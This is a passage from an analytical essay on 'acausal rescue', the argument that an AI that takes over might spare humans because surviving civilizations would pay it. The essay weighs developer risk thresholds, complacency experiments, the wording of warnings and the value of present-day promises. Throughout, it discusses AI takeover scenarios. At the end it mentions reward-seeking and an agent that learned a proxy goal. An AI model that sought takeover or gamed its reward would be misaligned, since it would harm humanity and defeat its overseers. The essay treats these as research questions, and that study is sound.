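| 90% | 3.57% | 2.71% | 3.57% |

A developer could easily overestimate the chance of rescue. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that a takeover would leave some humans alive. A developer who read this as a 75 percent chance of a rescued world worth 0.8 would accept a takeover risk of 2.5 percent. But Greenblatt also expects about half of all people to die in a takeover, so a developer who counted only lives should treat it as half of a total loss and accept a risk of 2 percent. At 2.5 percent, the expected loss would be a quarter above the limit, even if Greenblatt's figures were right.

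The risks also add up across companies. If five developers each release one model with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a takeover, the total risk is 4.9 percent. If all five raise their limits to 1.32 percent because of the same argument, the total risk becomes 6.4 percent.

This example assumes that developers weigh expected losses. Some companies may instead decide whether to release a model by testing what it can do. Such a rule doesn't consider the chance of rescue, though hope of rescue might still make a company's leaders less strict about the tests.

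### Signs of a change in behavior

There is no direct evidence that the argument for rescue has changed how anyone behaves. No researcher appears to have tested its effect in an experiment, and no laboratory or government appears to have cited it as a reason to take less care.

The only evidence in the comments under Matolcsi's post is people's own accounts. One commenter defended Soares's rebuttal by saying that the bad arguments it attacked were meant to change what people do now. Another replied that he didn't think many people who cared about AI safety were working on decision-theory schemes to control AIs. Neither gave an example of someone who had changed what they were doing.

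Matolcsi has more reason to relax than most people, because he thinks the argument that should convince an AI it is probably in a simulation should also convince us. If we are in one, friendly simulators might save us even if everything goes wrong. He left this hope out of his proposal because he didn't think people could affect it. He tentatively concluded that believing we are in a simulation shouldn't change what we do, although he found it "a little suspicious" that such a large claim about the world would make no practical difference.

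*Balancing safety and waste* is a similar case, though it may not concern acausal rescue at all. Its author guesses that the future will be better than the present whether or not the AI safety movement succeeds in shaping a superintelligence's values. The author still thinks a conscious effort to shape those values makes a good future much more likely, even given "quite exotic considerations."

These views come from people who care enough about AI risk to write about it. Someone who had lost interest in alignment after reading about rescue would have little reason to say so on LessWrong, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that the hope doesn't make people complacent.

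The nearest thing to an excuse is a claim that Yudkowsky describes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He says "e/accs," or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, commonly argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky answers that leaving the Earth its sunlight would use up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he says Arnault would refuse. The accelerationists' claim has nothing to do with acausal trade, and this account of it comes from an opponent. But it suggests that people who want to go ahead already have a simpler reassurance than Matolcsi's and wouldn't need his.

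### Experiments on solar geoengineering

Researchers have studied a similar worry in climate policy for years. Critics of solar geoengineering fear that people who hear about it will stop supporting cuts to greenhouse gas emissions. Solar geoengineering proposals aim to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Like acausal rescue, this would limit the damage from an earlier failure, in this case the failure to cut emissions.

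In April 2024, researchers in the United States randomly assigned 2,509 people to four groups. One group read a balanced account of particle spraying and its risks, another read about the need to cut emissions, a third read both, and a control group read neither. The technique was new to most participants. About 70 percent of those who had read about it knew that some experts considered it promising, compared with about 20 percent of the others. Everyone then rated eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards.

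Reading about geoengineering did not significantly change support for these policies. People who had read both texts supported them slightly more than the control group, by 0.053 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. Given these results, reading both texts is unlikely to have reduced support by more than about 0.01 standard deviations. People who had read about geoengineering also became less confident that technology could solve the problem without large emission cuts.

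People may behave differently when money is involved. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* measured donations to climate charities and clicks on petition links among 2,284 Americans, and also asked for their views. Information about geoengineering had no significant effect on what people did or said they supported. In a much larger Facebook experiment, with about 340,000 people, Merk and Wagner found that mentioning geoengineering mostly made people neither more nor less inclined to support an environmental charity. The exception, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), was that conservatives engaged more with a post that called the architects of Republican climate policy "madmen" and geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse."

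Rival AI companies have to consider each other's choices, unlike people answering a survey. The experiment in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* is closer to the companies' position. Its participants played a game in which groups facing a shared danger decided how much to cut emissions and whether to use geoengineering. The researchers again found no evidence of moral hazard.

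Some earlier results are less reassuring. Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that a highly optimistic description of geoengineering, which suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more," could make Americans less supportive of emission cuts. A more moderate description did not. In 2022, Andrews, Delton and Kline found no evidence that geoengineering made participants in their experiments complacent, but participants who had to make policy decisions expected it to make other people complacent. People might similarly overestimate how complacent the hope of rescue would make others.

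These experiments make it unlikely that a balanced account of acausal rescue would cause much complacency among the public. They are much weaker evidence about the leaders of an AI company, who have more to gain from relaxing than survey participants do. Geoengineering also sounds dangerous, so people may support emission cuts partly to avoid needing it, whereas rescue would come from strangers and require nothing from us in advance. An account of rescue that left out the deaths and the loss of control would sound much like the optimistic description that Raimi and colleagues tested.

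### Experiments with messages about AI

Reassuring messages about AI can reduce support for regulating it, at least when they concern the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's environmental effects on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing the adoption of AI-enabled technology, while negative messages raised support for regulation.

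This is the closest available test of whether reassurance about AI weakens support for controls, and it counts against dismissing the worry. But the positive messages were that AI would do some good, whereas the argument for rescue is that AI may take over the world and then not kill people, which is a much less attractive reason to oppose regulation.

Other experiments used alarming messages. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave one group excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the 97 people in the analysis took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors were about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second, meaning that the data fitted a change that many times better than no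 change.

However, the evidence was inconclusive on the fear that humans would lose control of AI, which is the question closest to takeover. Hou and colleagues also compared this group only with its own earlier answers, and they did not test a reassuring text or support for regulation. Their experiment shows that one reading session can change some opinions about AI, but not how long the change lasts or whether reassurance would reverse it.

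*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports survey results from a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 to 70 percent, and 96 percent of respondents agreed afterwards that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. If reassurance works the same way, it would make newcomers complacent more easily than alignment researchers, who have already heard the main arguments on both sides. But people who choose to attend an event on existential risk may be unusually open to such arguments, and a speaker in the room may persuade more than a post on a website.

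Outside experiments, concern about AI also tends to go with support for controls. In the 2023 US survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support regulating it, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. This doesn't prove that lowering people's sense of risk would change their support for regulation, since people who distrust companies may both see more danger and want more rules.

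Hardly any of this research includes the people who build AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is a partial exception, because it surveyed AI researchers as well as members of the public. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Before rating their support for the project, some read that safeguards were in place, some read that there were none, and a control group read nothing about safeguards. Support was much lower among those who read that there were none. This suggests that people's support for a risky AI project can depend heavily on whether they think someone has taken precautions. However, the experiment was about an AI's possible feelings rather than takeover, and a company's own safeguards are easier to believe in than a bargain with an unseen civilization.

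### Why the hope might make people more careful

News of a fallback can also frighten people. Someone who learns that scientists are seriously considering spraying acid into the sky to cool the planet may conclude that climate change is worse than she thought. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found that people in Germany who read about geoengineering became willing to pay more to offset their carbon emissions. Someone who learns that AI researchers are working out what distant civilizations might offer an AI to spare us could react the same way.

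This reaction wouldn't have to be strong to outweigh the reassurance. Suppose a survival-focused person thinks a takeover is 10 percent likely, and hearing about possible rescue lowers her estimate of the loss from one by 24 percent. If the news also raises her estimate of the probability above about 13.2 percent, her expected loss goes up and she has reason to take more care. People who already know how worried researchers are would learn less from the news, so this effect should be weakest inside AI companies.

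The defenders of rescue also discourage complacency. Matolcsi warns against it and writes that building a misaligned AI that escapes human control would still be "a really, really bad idea." The commenter who hoped for help from more competent aliens added that this was "even less good to depend on." People who read the full argument will see these warnings, but a developer looking for an excuse, or a lobbyist supplying one, can quote the conclusion without them.

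## What public warnings about AI should say about rescue

A lobbyist who says an AI would probably leave people alive, without mentioning the deaths or the loss of control, makes a takeover sound better than it would be. Matolcsi thinks Soares and Yudkowsky exaggerate the danger. He says they tell people there is a more than 90 percent chance that AI will kill their children, and leave out the chance that another civilization will give the AI something in return for sparing them. He ends *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* by asking people either to stop saying there is a more than 80 percent chance that AI will kill literally everyone or to explain why his argument is wrong.

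### What the 80 percent claim requires

The claim combines two estimates, the chance of a takeover and the chance that a takeover kills everyone. Greenblatt understood Soares to put the chance of a takeover at about 85 percent. For the total to reach 80 percent, at least 94 percent of takeovers would then have to end in extinction. If acausal rescue saved some people in 30 percent of takeovers, the total would fall to about 60 percent, while a 1 percent chance of rescue would leave it at 84 percent. So a person can make the claim consistently, but only if they think it very unlikely that an AI would spare anyone for any reason, including rescue and kindness.

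Soares does hold this view, and he explained why at length in the comments. He conceded part of the argument but still expected survivors to have little to trade and strange aliens to outbid them. He told anyone wondering what to expect after an intelligence explosion to expect "oblivion." That meets Matolcsi's demand for an explanation, but most people who hear the warning will never see it.

### The appeal to children

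Matolcsi's angrier complaint is about motives. When a reader of Soares's 2022 post suggested that surviving branches of humanity might give up resources to save the lost ones, Soares gave several reasons for doubt. One was that a single big universe is probably more than twice as much "Fun" as two small ones, so survivors would have better uses for their resources. Matolcsi replied that anyone who relies on this reason should also tell parents that humanity could make their children's deaths much less likely by setting aside a billionth of its future resources, but that the speaker would rather keep the resources. He argued that someone who refuses to give up so little cares mainly about humanity's cosmic potential and should stop talking about children.

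This would be a fair charge against a person who thought there were enough resources for a rescue, declined to commit them, and still appealed to parents' fears. Soares doesn't fit that description, because his main objection was that the survivors wouldn't have enough to buy one, in which case it hardly matters whether they would want to. He also wrote that he hoped humanity, if it reached the stars, would buy the victims of other AIs and give them good lives out of kindness.

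Habryka fits the description a little better. He wasn't sure he would want to spend anything on saving people in lost worlds, since a surviving civilization could more easily recreate Earth in its own universe. But Matolcsi told him that he respected utilitarians and had no objection to anyone who didn't make the emotional argument about children.

The disclosure that Matolcsi wants includes the claim that a commitment by people alive today would make children safer, but Soares and others dispute that too.

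### Does "everyone dies" mislead?

Habryka thought that "literally everyone you know dies" described an AI takeover more accurately than a story in which trades across the multiverse might save a particular listener. He was confident that such a story would mislead people who hadn't done the considerable careful thinking needed to follow it. He also thought it was a mistake to mention these trades before people understood that having to rely on them would already be an atrocity. He saw little comfort in a few survivors because he regards the loss of humanity's future as far worse than billions of deaths.

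Habryka also argued that if a successful civilization can pay AIs elsewhere to change what they do, it can make nearly any forecast false. People could win an argument about how quickly AI will advance by promising to pay for their own prediction to come true. He admitted that paying to stay alive is more reasonable than paying to win an argument, but he thought both cases used the same twisted reasoning.

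Greenblatt accepted that trade could prevent almost any harm on a human scale, except harm the AI needed to cause to win. But he was forecasting what an AI would physically do on Earth, and he didn't know whether it was more than 50 percent likely to kill everyone a listener knows.

Much of this disagreement is about which kind of survival to expect. If an AI leaves families in Argentina living in their homes, "everyone dies" is false in the ordinary sense, whatever the AI's reason for sparing them. If it kills them and sells recordings of their minds to aliens, most listeners would say that they died. If people survive in any form, Soares mainly expects something like the second outcome, and he thinks "the AI kills us all" describes it well. Greenblatt gives the first outcome a real chance. Habryka went further, saying that "dying" isn't very meaningful once an AI can rebuild brains from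 scratch, which would be a reason to avoid "everyone dies" as much as "some people live."

Soares was often happy to add that aliens might buy a listener's brain state, but he refused to add it to every warning. He compared always adding it to telling people to wear seatbelts and then mentioning that, on some exotic theories, nobody can die. The comparison works if rescue is about as unlikely as that. Someone who gives rescue a 1 percent chance can honestly leave it out of a short warning, but if they give it 30 percent, saying that everyone will die misreports what they believe.

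### Four wordings compared

The debate produced several short descriptions of a takeover. Matolcsi quotes Christiano's with approval, and Greenblatt revised his after Habryka objected to an earlier draft.

| Wording | What it asserts | What it omits | Whom it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares: "The AIs will kill us all," except perhaps where aliens pay for our brain states | Nobody goes on living on Earth | How likely a takeover is, and any chance that the AI leaves people physically alive | A parent who takes extinction to be certain |
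| Christiano: takeover has a "~50% probability of killing billions" and is probably an irreversible mistake even if it doesn't | Mass death is about as likely as not, and takeover is bad either way | What survivors would lose, and how likely extinction is | A listener who assumes that the survivors would rebuild and govern themselves |
| Greenblatt: takeover "would eliminate humanity's control over its future" and probably kill billions | Loss of control in every case, and mass death in many | A figure for the deaths, and the possibility that nobody survives | An official who thinks that the worst case leaves most countries standing |
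| Habryka: "literally everyone you know dies" | The listener, family and friends are all killed | Any chance of survival, and the lost future that he considers the main harm | A survival-focused person who counts every takeover as a total loss when choosing what to work on |

Greenblatt's first draft was close to Christiano's sentence. Habryka objected that killing billions is "vastly vastly vastly less bad" than destroying humanity's future, and Greenblatt then put the loss of control first. That was an improvement, because loss of control is the one harm that happens even in Matolcsi's good case, where the AI rules a living Earth. Matolcsi recommends stressing takeover rather than extinction, partly because a warning about takeover is easier to justify and partly because people dislike the idea of AIs ruling over them anyway.

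People can't work out their own risk from the word "billions." If half of all takeovers kill 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people and the other half kill nobody, a listener has a 12.5 percent chance of dying in a takeover. If the deadly half instead kill everyone, the chance is 50 percent. Christiano's sentence is true in both cases. A speaker with a definite estimate could give it, as Greenblatt did a year later when he wrote that he expected about half of all people to die.

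Greenblatt also thought it fair to say that the AI "might leave you alone," as long as the speaker added that nobody really knows and that huge numbers of people may well die. Habryka was right to dislike the phrase, because an AI that spared Earth under Matolcsi's terms would still decide which technologies people could have. A listener would be unlikely to guess that from "leave you alone."

Of the four, Greenblatt's final wording suits a general audience best, because it stays true whether the AI spares some people or nobody. But it would be a poor choice for Soares, who expects extinction and would understate his view by speaking only of billions.

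### Rebutting weak arguments

Greenblatt proposed that anyone who debunks a bad argument should explain the limits of the debunking, particularly if a stronger argument sounds similar. More basically, he said writers shouldn't claim or strongly imply that refuting some bad arguments for a conclusion is strong evidence against the conclusion. He thought several posts by Soares and Yudkowsky broke these rules, including Soares's 2022 post on decision theory.

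Soares began *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* with a suggestion he had seen on Twitter, that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity "a few stars/galaxies/whatever" on game-theoretic grounds. He wrote that a paperclip maximizer cooperates only when cooperating gets it more paperclips. He blamed the suggestion on a misunderstanding of logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes updateless decision theory. People imagine that agents who follow it are friendly to one another.

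He was right about that, but acausal rescue relies on the same principle. Matolcsi's AI spares the Earth because it expects more paperclips in return. So Soares refuted a bad reason for thinking that an AI would leave people something, but not the better one. Readers could easily confuse the two reasons because both lead to the same hopeful conclusion.

Habryka defended the post and valued it for attacking arguments meant to change what people do now. He took its main point to be the same as his own, that pessimists about alignment should stay pessimistic. Matolcsi replied that about half the post dealt with hopes that had no bearing on present action, such as friends elsewhere in the multiverse saving us. He predicted that most readers, if polled, would say they took the post to mean that no clever decision theory would save them and their loved ones if alignment failed. Nobody ran the poll,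 but Matolcsi himself had read the post that way, and Greenblatt had understood it similarly. Habryka agreed that some people were likely to confuse the two claims and that a section on the post's scope would have improved it.

Greenblatt's norm is reasonable here because Soares could have followed it with little effort. Writers can't answer every stronger argument that someone might invent later, but a commenter had already raised this one under Soares's post, and he had replied with his objections. He could have added a short note to the post saying that payment by surviving civilizations was a separate question and explaining why he doubted it.

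Greenblatt made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 is a good answer to people who expect an AI to spare the Earth just because the solar system is so big. But Arnault would hand over $77 for something he valued at $100, and rescue is an offer of that kind. Yudkowsky's title rules out sparing the Earth even in exchange for something, which his comparison doesn't support.

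The norm also applies to people who defend rescue. Soares objected that Matolcsi's title was not a fair summary, since nobody in the plan would be bamboozling an AI. Matolcsi had already admitted this in a footnote. He chose "bamboozle" because Soares had used it and he "thought it sounded cool." The plan actually depends on luckier worlds giving up resources to rescue unluckier ones. However, his post also lists ways the plan could fail, the sort of qualification Greenblatt wants from the other side.

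### Later public writing

Soares returned to the question of plain speech in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He urged people to name the danger that really worries them, even in policy work, instead of a milder one they expect to be better received. His evidence included early reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This suggests that such people will listen to a blunt warning, but it doesn't show that adding a sentence about possible survivors would have made them stop listening.

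In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares suggested that speakers judge themselves by whether they have conveyed the core of the situation and how dire it looks to them. He worried that people on LessWrong focus so much on whether AI might go fine "because we're all in a simulation anyway," or whether the risk of death is 25 or 90 percent, that they sound unsure about everything when an official asks for their opinion, even though they are sure that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they're doing.

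One commenter agreed about candor but did not believe that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence. They suggested that people find a position they can state without embarrassment, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another commenter thought the difference between 25 and 90 percent did matter. At the lower estimate, a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse, so this commenter couldn't honestly say "this should stop" without saying how. They compared such a demand to that of leftists in Iran who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime, when a great deal depended on how it ended.

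Not every speaker can therefore pass Soares's test by saying "everyone dies." Someone with Greenblatt's beliefs would pass by saying that a takeover would probably kill billions, but not by predicting certain extinction. A speaker can also pass without mentioning rescue in a brief conversation with an official, where there may be time for only one point.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a deal that sounds a little like rescue, on a page called *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*. Humans agree to let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises to spend a significant share of the universe on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would break its promise, because it probably wouldn't value honesty for its own sake and nobody could punish it once it was powerful. They add that even if it could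 bind itself, humans couldn't tell a real commitment from a false one, because they can't work out from a young AI's mind what the later superintelligence would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that two superintelligences could make a deal with each other and keep it. Researchers at MIRI wrote programs that played a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots therefore cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. Humans can't make deals this way, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence won't give up even small amounts of resources to keep a promise to humans.

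In acausal rescue, though, the AI bargains with the superintelligence of a surviving civilization rather than making a promise to the humans it spares. That superintelligence might be able to predict the AI well enough to reward only AIs that cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about human gullibility doesn't rule out that bargain, and their account of FairBot helps explain how it could work. They could still raise Greenblatt's objection that a young AI may have to decide before it can make such predictions itself. If they added that objection to the page, with a sentence explaining that rewards from other civilizations are a different proposal, they would answer Matolcsi's request where ordinary readers could find it.

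## Whether a promise made today can help

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would keep a promise to people, but Matolcsi's plan relies on people to keep the promise. If humanity succeeds and Matolcsi lives to see it, he intends to spend part of his share of the universe on AIs that spare their makers, and he encourages others to do the same.

A promise like this could help in three ways. It could bind the people who make it, so that they keep it after a success even if they no longer want to. A future AI might read it and conclude that successful civilizations keep such promises. It could also be correlated with decisions on other planets, so that someone who promises here has reason to expect similar people elsewhere to promise too. A promise can have one of these effects without the others. For example, it might convince an AI even if its author would never have kept it.

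### Binding one's future self

In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised Matolcsi not to commit to the plan. Shlegeris recommended promising only to think carefully about the argument once superintelligence arrives, and to carry out the plan if it still seems good. He called acausal trade "potentially really scary" and saw no need for strong commitments.

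Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that people could commit even if they wanted to, because he saw nothing they could do today that would bind them after a success. Without a commitment, he wrote, the proposal is much weaker, because nobody knows whether the survivors will decide to keep their side of the deal.

Matolcsi wanted to promise more than careful thought because he worried that a future self who "thinks carefully" with nothing at stake would decide that he was a total utilitarian after all. He was afraid that AI would kill everyone he loved, and giving up a tiny part of the universe to prevent that seemed obviously worthwhile. After a success, he and his friends would be safe, and a million years might have passed. Ten planets would then seem like a lot to give up for a trade that no longer protected anyone he knew. He meant his promise as his present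 self yelling at that future self to give them up anyway.

Wei Dai didn't see why the future self would keep the promise. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that the adult would usually keep a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. For someone with $10 million, that is ten cents. Ben Pace wrote that he had known some adults who made such commitments to themselves, though he wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through.

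Wei Dai replied that people might keep a vow that requires little sacrifice because they suspect they owe something to their former selves, but that people in the far future probably wouldn't feel this way. He also thought the sacrifice would seem larger to them. A rich person today hardly misses ten cents because he has already bought most of what he wants. But a future utilitarian filling galaxies with happy lives would value the last galaxy as much as the first, and a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe is about 150 galaxies.

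This second reply shows that keeping the vow would mean a real loss, but not that people would break it. The loss is only one part in a hundred million of what the utilitarian cares about. If he gives even slightly more weight than that to keeping his word, or to the chance that his utilitarianism is mistaken, he will keep the vow. Matolcsi said that the common-sense factions in his own moral parliament held far more than one in a hundred million seats. Wei Dai's first reply is more serious, because someone who gives no weight to old promises would break the vow however small the loss.

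The disagreement resembles an older puzzle, Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts he will pay her when they reach a cash machine. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying. A surviving civilization is like the man at the cash machine, since it is already safe when the time comes to keep its promise.

Soares would pay the driver, but not because he had promised to. He wrote that when he stands at the machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. He expects some competent civilizations to pay for rescues by the same reasoning, without any commitment. Another commenter, Anthony DiGiovanni, thought the man would be better off keeping his money once he reached the machine, even though the man had earlier wanted the driver to predict that he would pay. Wei Dai found it puzzling that the earlier self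 should overrule the later one, who knows more about which world is real. He said he no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory, and that if his future self followed something like it, it would be because he thought it was right, not because he had once committed to it.

One way to make a commitment last is to build it into an AI. Wei Dai noted that if people built updateless decision theory into their AIs, the AIs might use it forever. He disapproved of this even more strongly, since the AIs would keep following a theory that might be wrong. Writing the terms of Matolcsi's trade into an AI would carry the same risk. Greenblatt thought those exact terms probably wouldn't work, partly because the payment was wrong, and expected people to find a much better approach later.

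A promise that binds no one can still have some effect by helping people remember. Matolcsi relied on this when the commenter TsviBT asked whether his argument also required people to be kind to crows, since intelligent descendants of crows might control a universe somewhere and want to reward species that treat their relatives well. Matolcsi doubted that they would care much about ordinary crows, because people don't care much more about baboons than about hippos. No crow 50 million years ago wished for a commitment like his, but humanity's successors might include people who were alive in 2024, had feared that AI would kill their families, and had wished for one.

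Matolcsi eventually accepted Shlegeris's advice not to promise specific actions, because people haven't yet worked out how to handle blackmail in acausal trade. He promised instead that if humanity wins and he is alive, he will remember how frightening it was not to know the outcome. He also promised to argue for something like the plan, and to put a significant part of his own resources into it if necessary, provided that nobody has found a new reason against it and it would take only a small fraction of the universe. He asked others who fear AI but are not strict utilitarians to post similar promises, or at least to mark their agreement with his.

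This seems about as strong as an honest promise can be at present. It lets his future self refuse if the plan turns out to be dangerous, but not just because he no longer feels afraid. But nothing enforces that distinction, and a future self who wanted to keep his planets could probably find a new reason to refuse.

### Evidence for a future AI

Matolcsi said he published his post mainly because a misaligned AI that takes over our world might find it and see that some people really would have kept their side of the deal. He thought this would be fairly strong evidence that similar civilizations make similar commitments when they are unsure of success, and so that the AI is probably in one of their simulations.

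The AI would read the post in a world where its author had lost and couldn't keep the promise. The promise is useful to the AI only as evidence of what people say in worlds where they win. If the winners are much more careful than we are, as Soares suspects, our promise is a poor guide to what they will do.

How much the evidence matters depends on how confident the AI needs to be that survivors will keep the promise. Suppose that alignment succeeds in one world in ten, that sparing people delays the AI by a year, and that survivors who keep the promise give up a millionth of their resources. By the earlier formula, what they give up is about 11 times what the AIs in the lost worlds give up. An AI should therefore spare people if it thinks the chance that survivors will keep the promise is more than about 9 percent.

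The commenter avturchin replied to Wei Dai that a young AI wouldn't know whether people would keep their commitment, so it would put the chance at 50 percent and take the deal. Not knowing doesn't always justify a 50 percent estimate, but in this example the AI could be much more doubtful and still accept. If it starts at 50 percent, it would already accept, so a promise that raises its estimate to 60 percent wouldn't change its decision.

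A promise makes a difference only if it raises the AI's estimate above the 9 percent threshold. If the AI starts at 5 percent, a promise that is twice as common in civilizations that pay as in those that don't would raise its estimate to 9.5 percent, just enough. If it starts at one in a thousand, the promise would have to be about a hundred times as common. An online comment is unlikely to be such strong evidence, because it takes a few minutes to write and someone who doesn't intend to pay might write it anyway, hoping to protect her family.

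The AI would have other evidence. Matolcsi calls his proposal natural and notes that others had suggested versions of it, so an AI that understood people well might expect some survivors to reward it even if he had never written about the idea. Another commenter thought an AI might suspect a simulation without any promise. If alignment looked like a problem that intelligent beings usually solve, a simulation could explain why the people around the AI seemed to have failed.

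The people who promised might not own anything to give. If survivors divided the universe equally among the people now alive, 8,000 of them would own a millionth of it, so 800,000 people could supply the millionth needed in this example by giving 1 percent each. If a government or an aligned AI decided how to use the universe instead, their promises would count only as far as it respected them. Matolcsi used equal shares as a rough model and didn't expect exactly that to happen.

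Chakrabarti (2025) revised a 2023 open letter by James Miller and three co-authors that asks future AIs to spare humanity. The letter is meant to end up in training data, so that an AI would already know its contents. Its authors "personally commit" to treating kindly any AI that they have power over and believe deserves moral concern, whether in a simulation or in reality. They can't guarantee that others will do the same, but think rational beings might adopt the practice for acausal reasons. Chakrabarti admits that the effort is probably quixotic.

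Unlike Matolcsi's promise, this one doesn't depend on whether an AI spares people. It covers any AI that deserves moral concern, including one that has harmed people, which weakens it as an incentive, though elsewhere the letter suggests that an AI in a simulation would probably fare better if it treated humanity well. The unconditional promise may still be worth making for the AI's sake, and it could show that people tend to be generous, but an AI deciding whether to kill everyone would learn more from a promise with conditions.

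### Correlation with other civilizations

Soares used the example of a child who admires a fireman to express doubt that a decision here to spend resources on rescue is much evidence of similar decisions elsewhere. A promise is less direct evidence, because it has to be evidence of promises elsewhere, and those promises then have to change what people do after they succeed at alignment.

Suppose a woman on Earth thinks the chance that someone like her on another planet will promise is 50 percent if she doesn't promise and 60 percent if she does. Suppose also that promising raises the other person's chance of paying after a success from 40 to 50 percent. Her promise then raises her estimate that the other person will pay by 10 percent of 10 percentage points, or 1 percentage point. If Wei Dai is right that old vows have no force, her promise doesn't raise her estimate at all.

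The decision to pay is probably a better sign of what other survivors do, because they face the same choice with the same knowledge. Greenblatt made the related point that people don't need to work out the details of a deal now for it to succeed, as long as they choose well in the worlds where they avoid a takeover. An aligned superintelligence would then make the bargain on their behalf, and it could do so even if no one had promised anything in 2024.

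### When Greenblatt thinks a commitment matters

Greenblatt thought that committing in advance was important only for people who reason evidentially and care much less about saving other worlds than about saving their own.

A woman who cares as much about people in lost worlds as about people in her own will still want to save them if her world succeeds, so she can wait and help them then. A woman who cares only about her own world will have no such wish once it is safe. But before she knows the outcome, she wants other civilizations to commit to rescues, because hers may need one. If she reasons evidentially, her own commitment is evidence that they are committing too, which gives her a reason to commit today that will disappear if her world succeeds.

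If the same woman reasoned causally, she wouldn't have this reason, because her commitment doesn't cause aliens to do anything. If she were updateless, she would pay after a success even if she hadn't promised to, because she would have chosen that policy before learning the result. Greenblatt suggested being roughly updateless and making one general commitment to follow whatever decision theory turns out to be right.

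Matolcsi may be one of the few people who meet both conditions. He expects to become less willing to pay once his friends are safe, and he treats his own choice as evidence of what others choose. But a commitment would help him only if it could bind his future self to pay, and Wei Dai denies that it could. Greenblatt's general commitment has the same problem, since a future self who had rejected updateless reasoning could reject that commitment too.

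In a later comment in the same discussion, Greenblatt described an exception involving the timing problem, which is that the AI gives up the most by sparing people while it may still predict too poorly for an ordinary acausal trade. He thought a binding, well-specified commitment from humanity could work in this case. People here would survive only if aliens or other branches of humanity made similar commitments, because people in a world lost to AI couldn't deliver what they promised.

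A promise could help because it gives the AI an easier question to answer. Someone who finds a lost dog and sees a poster offering $50 doesn't need to work out how much the owner loves the dog. Likewise, a young AI would struggle to predict what a superintelligence in another galaxy will value in a million years, but it might find it easier to judge whether people like those whose writing it was trained on would keep a promise that takes a tiny part of what they own.

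Even a clear commitment would probably offer the AI too little to change how it fights. It could matter more after the AI has won but before it has become much wiser. The AI would then be deciding whether to turn the Earth into a factory, and a tiny payment could make up for the delay caused by sparing the planet.

Shlegeris pointed out that the AI might not need to decide so early. It could leave people alive until it could run powerful simulations, then work out whether the trade was real and kill them if it wasn't. Greenblatt replied that most of the loss the AI should expect from sparing people comes before it is that capable. Waiting would also break Matolcsi's terms, which require the AI to bind itself before it becomes much smarter. So the AI might have to rely on something it can read, such as a promise.

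But the exception is hard to satisfy, because people would have to find a way to bind their successors, and a young AI would have to be able to tell that they had. Matolcsi's actual promise is neither binding nor well specified, and he left it that way because a more rigid one could be dangerous.

### Whether AIs would respond at all

The commenter who dismissed such proposals as wishful thinking expected that simulation arguments would not bother an AI unless people specially designed it to be open to them. Mitchell Porter compared the theories of acausal trade to particle physics before 2012. Physicists correctly expected to find the Higgs boson, but many also expected other new particles with it and wrote thousands of papers about them, and only the Higgs appeared. Porter thought advanced AI may likewise bring a real surprise that is quite different from the ones people now describe in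 detail.

Matolcsi was more hopeful because training already requires AIs to predict what people will reward. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation would similarly have to predict what the simulators will reward, which is harder because it has never dealt with them. He published his terms partly as a hint about what the simulators might want.

Reward-seeking is a simpler case, in which an AI behaves well because it wants a high score from its training process or from whoever is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for measuring this tendency. The paper illustrates the underlying problem with an AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, an AI that treats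 people well may be doing so for a reason that would no longer apply after a takeover.

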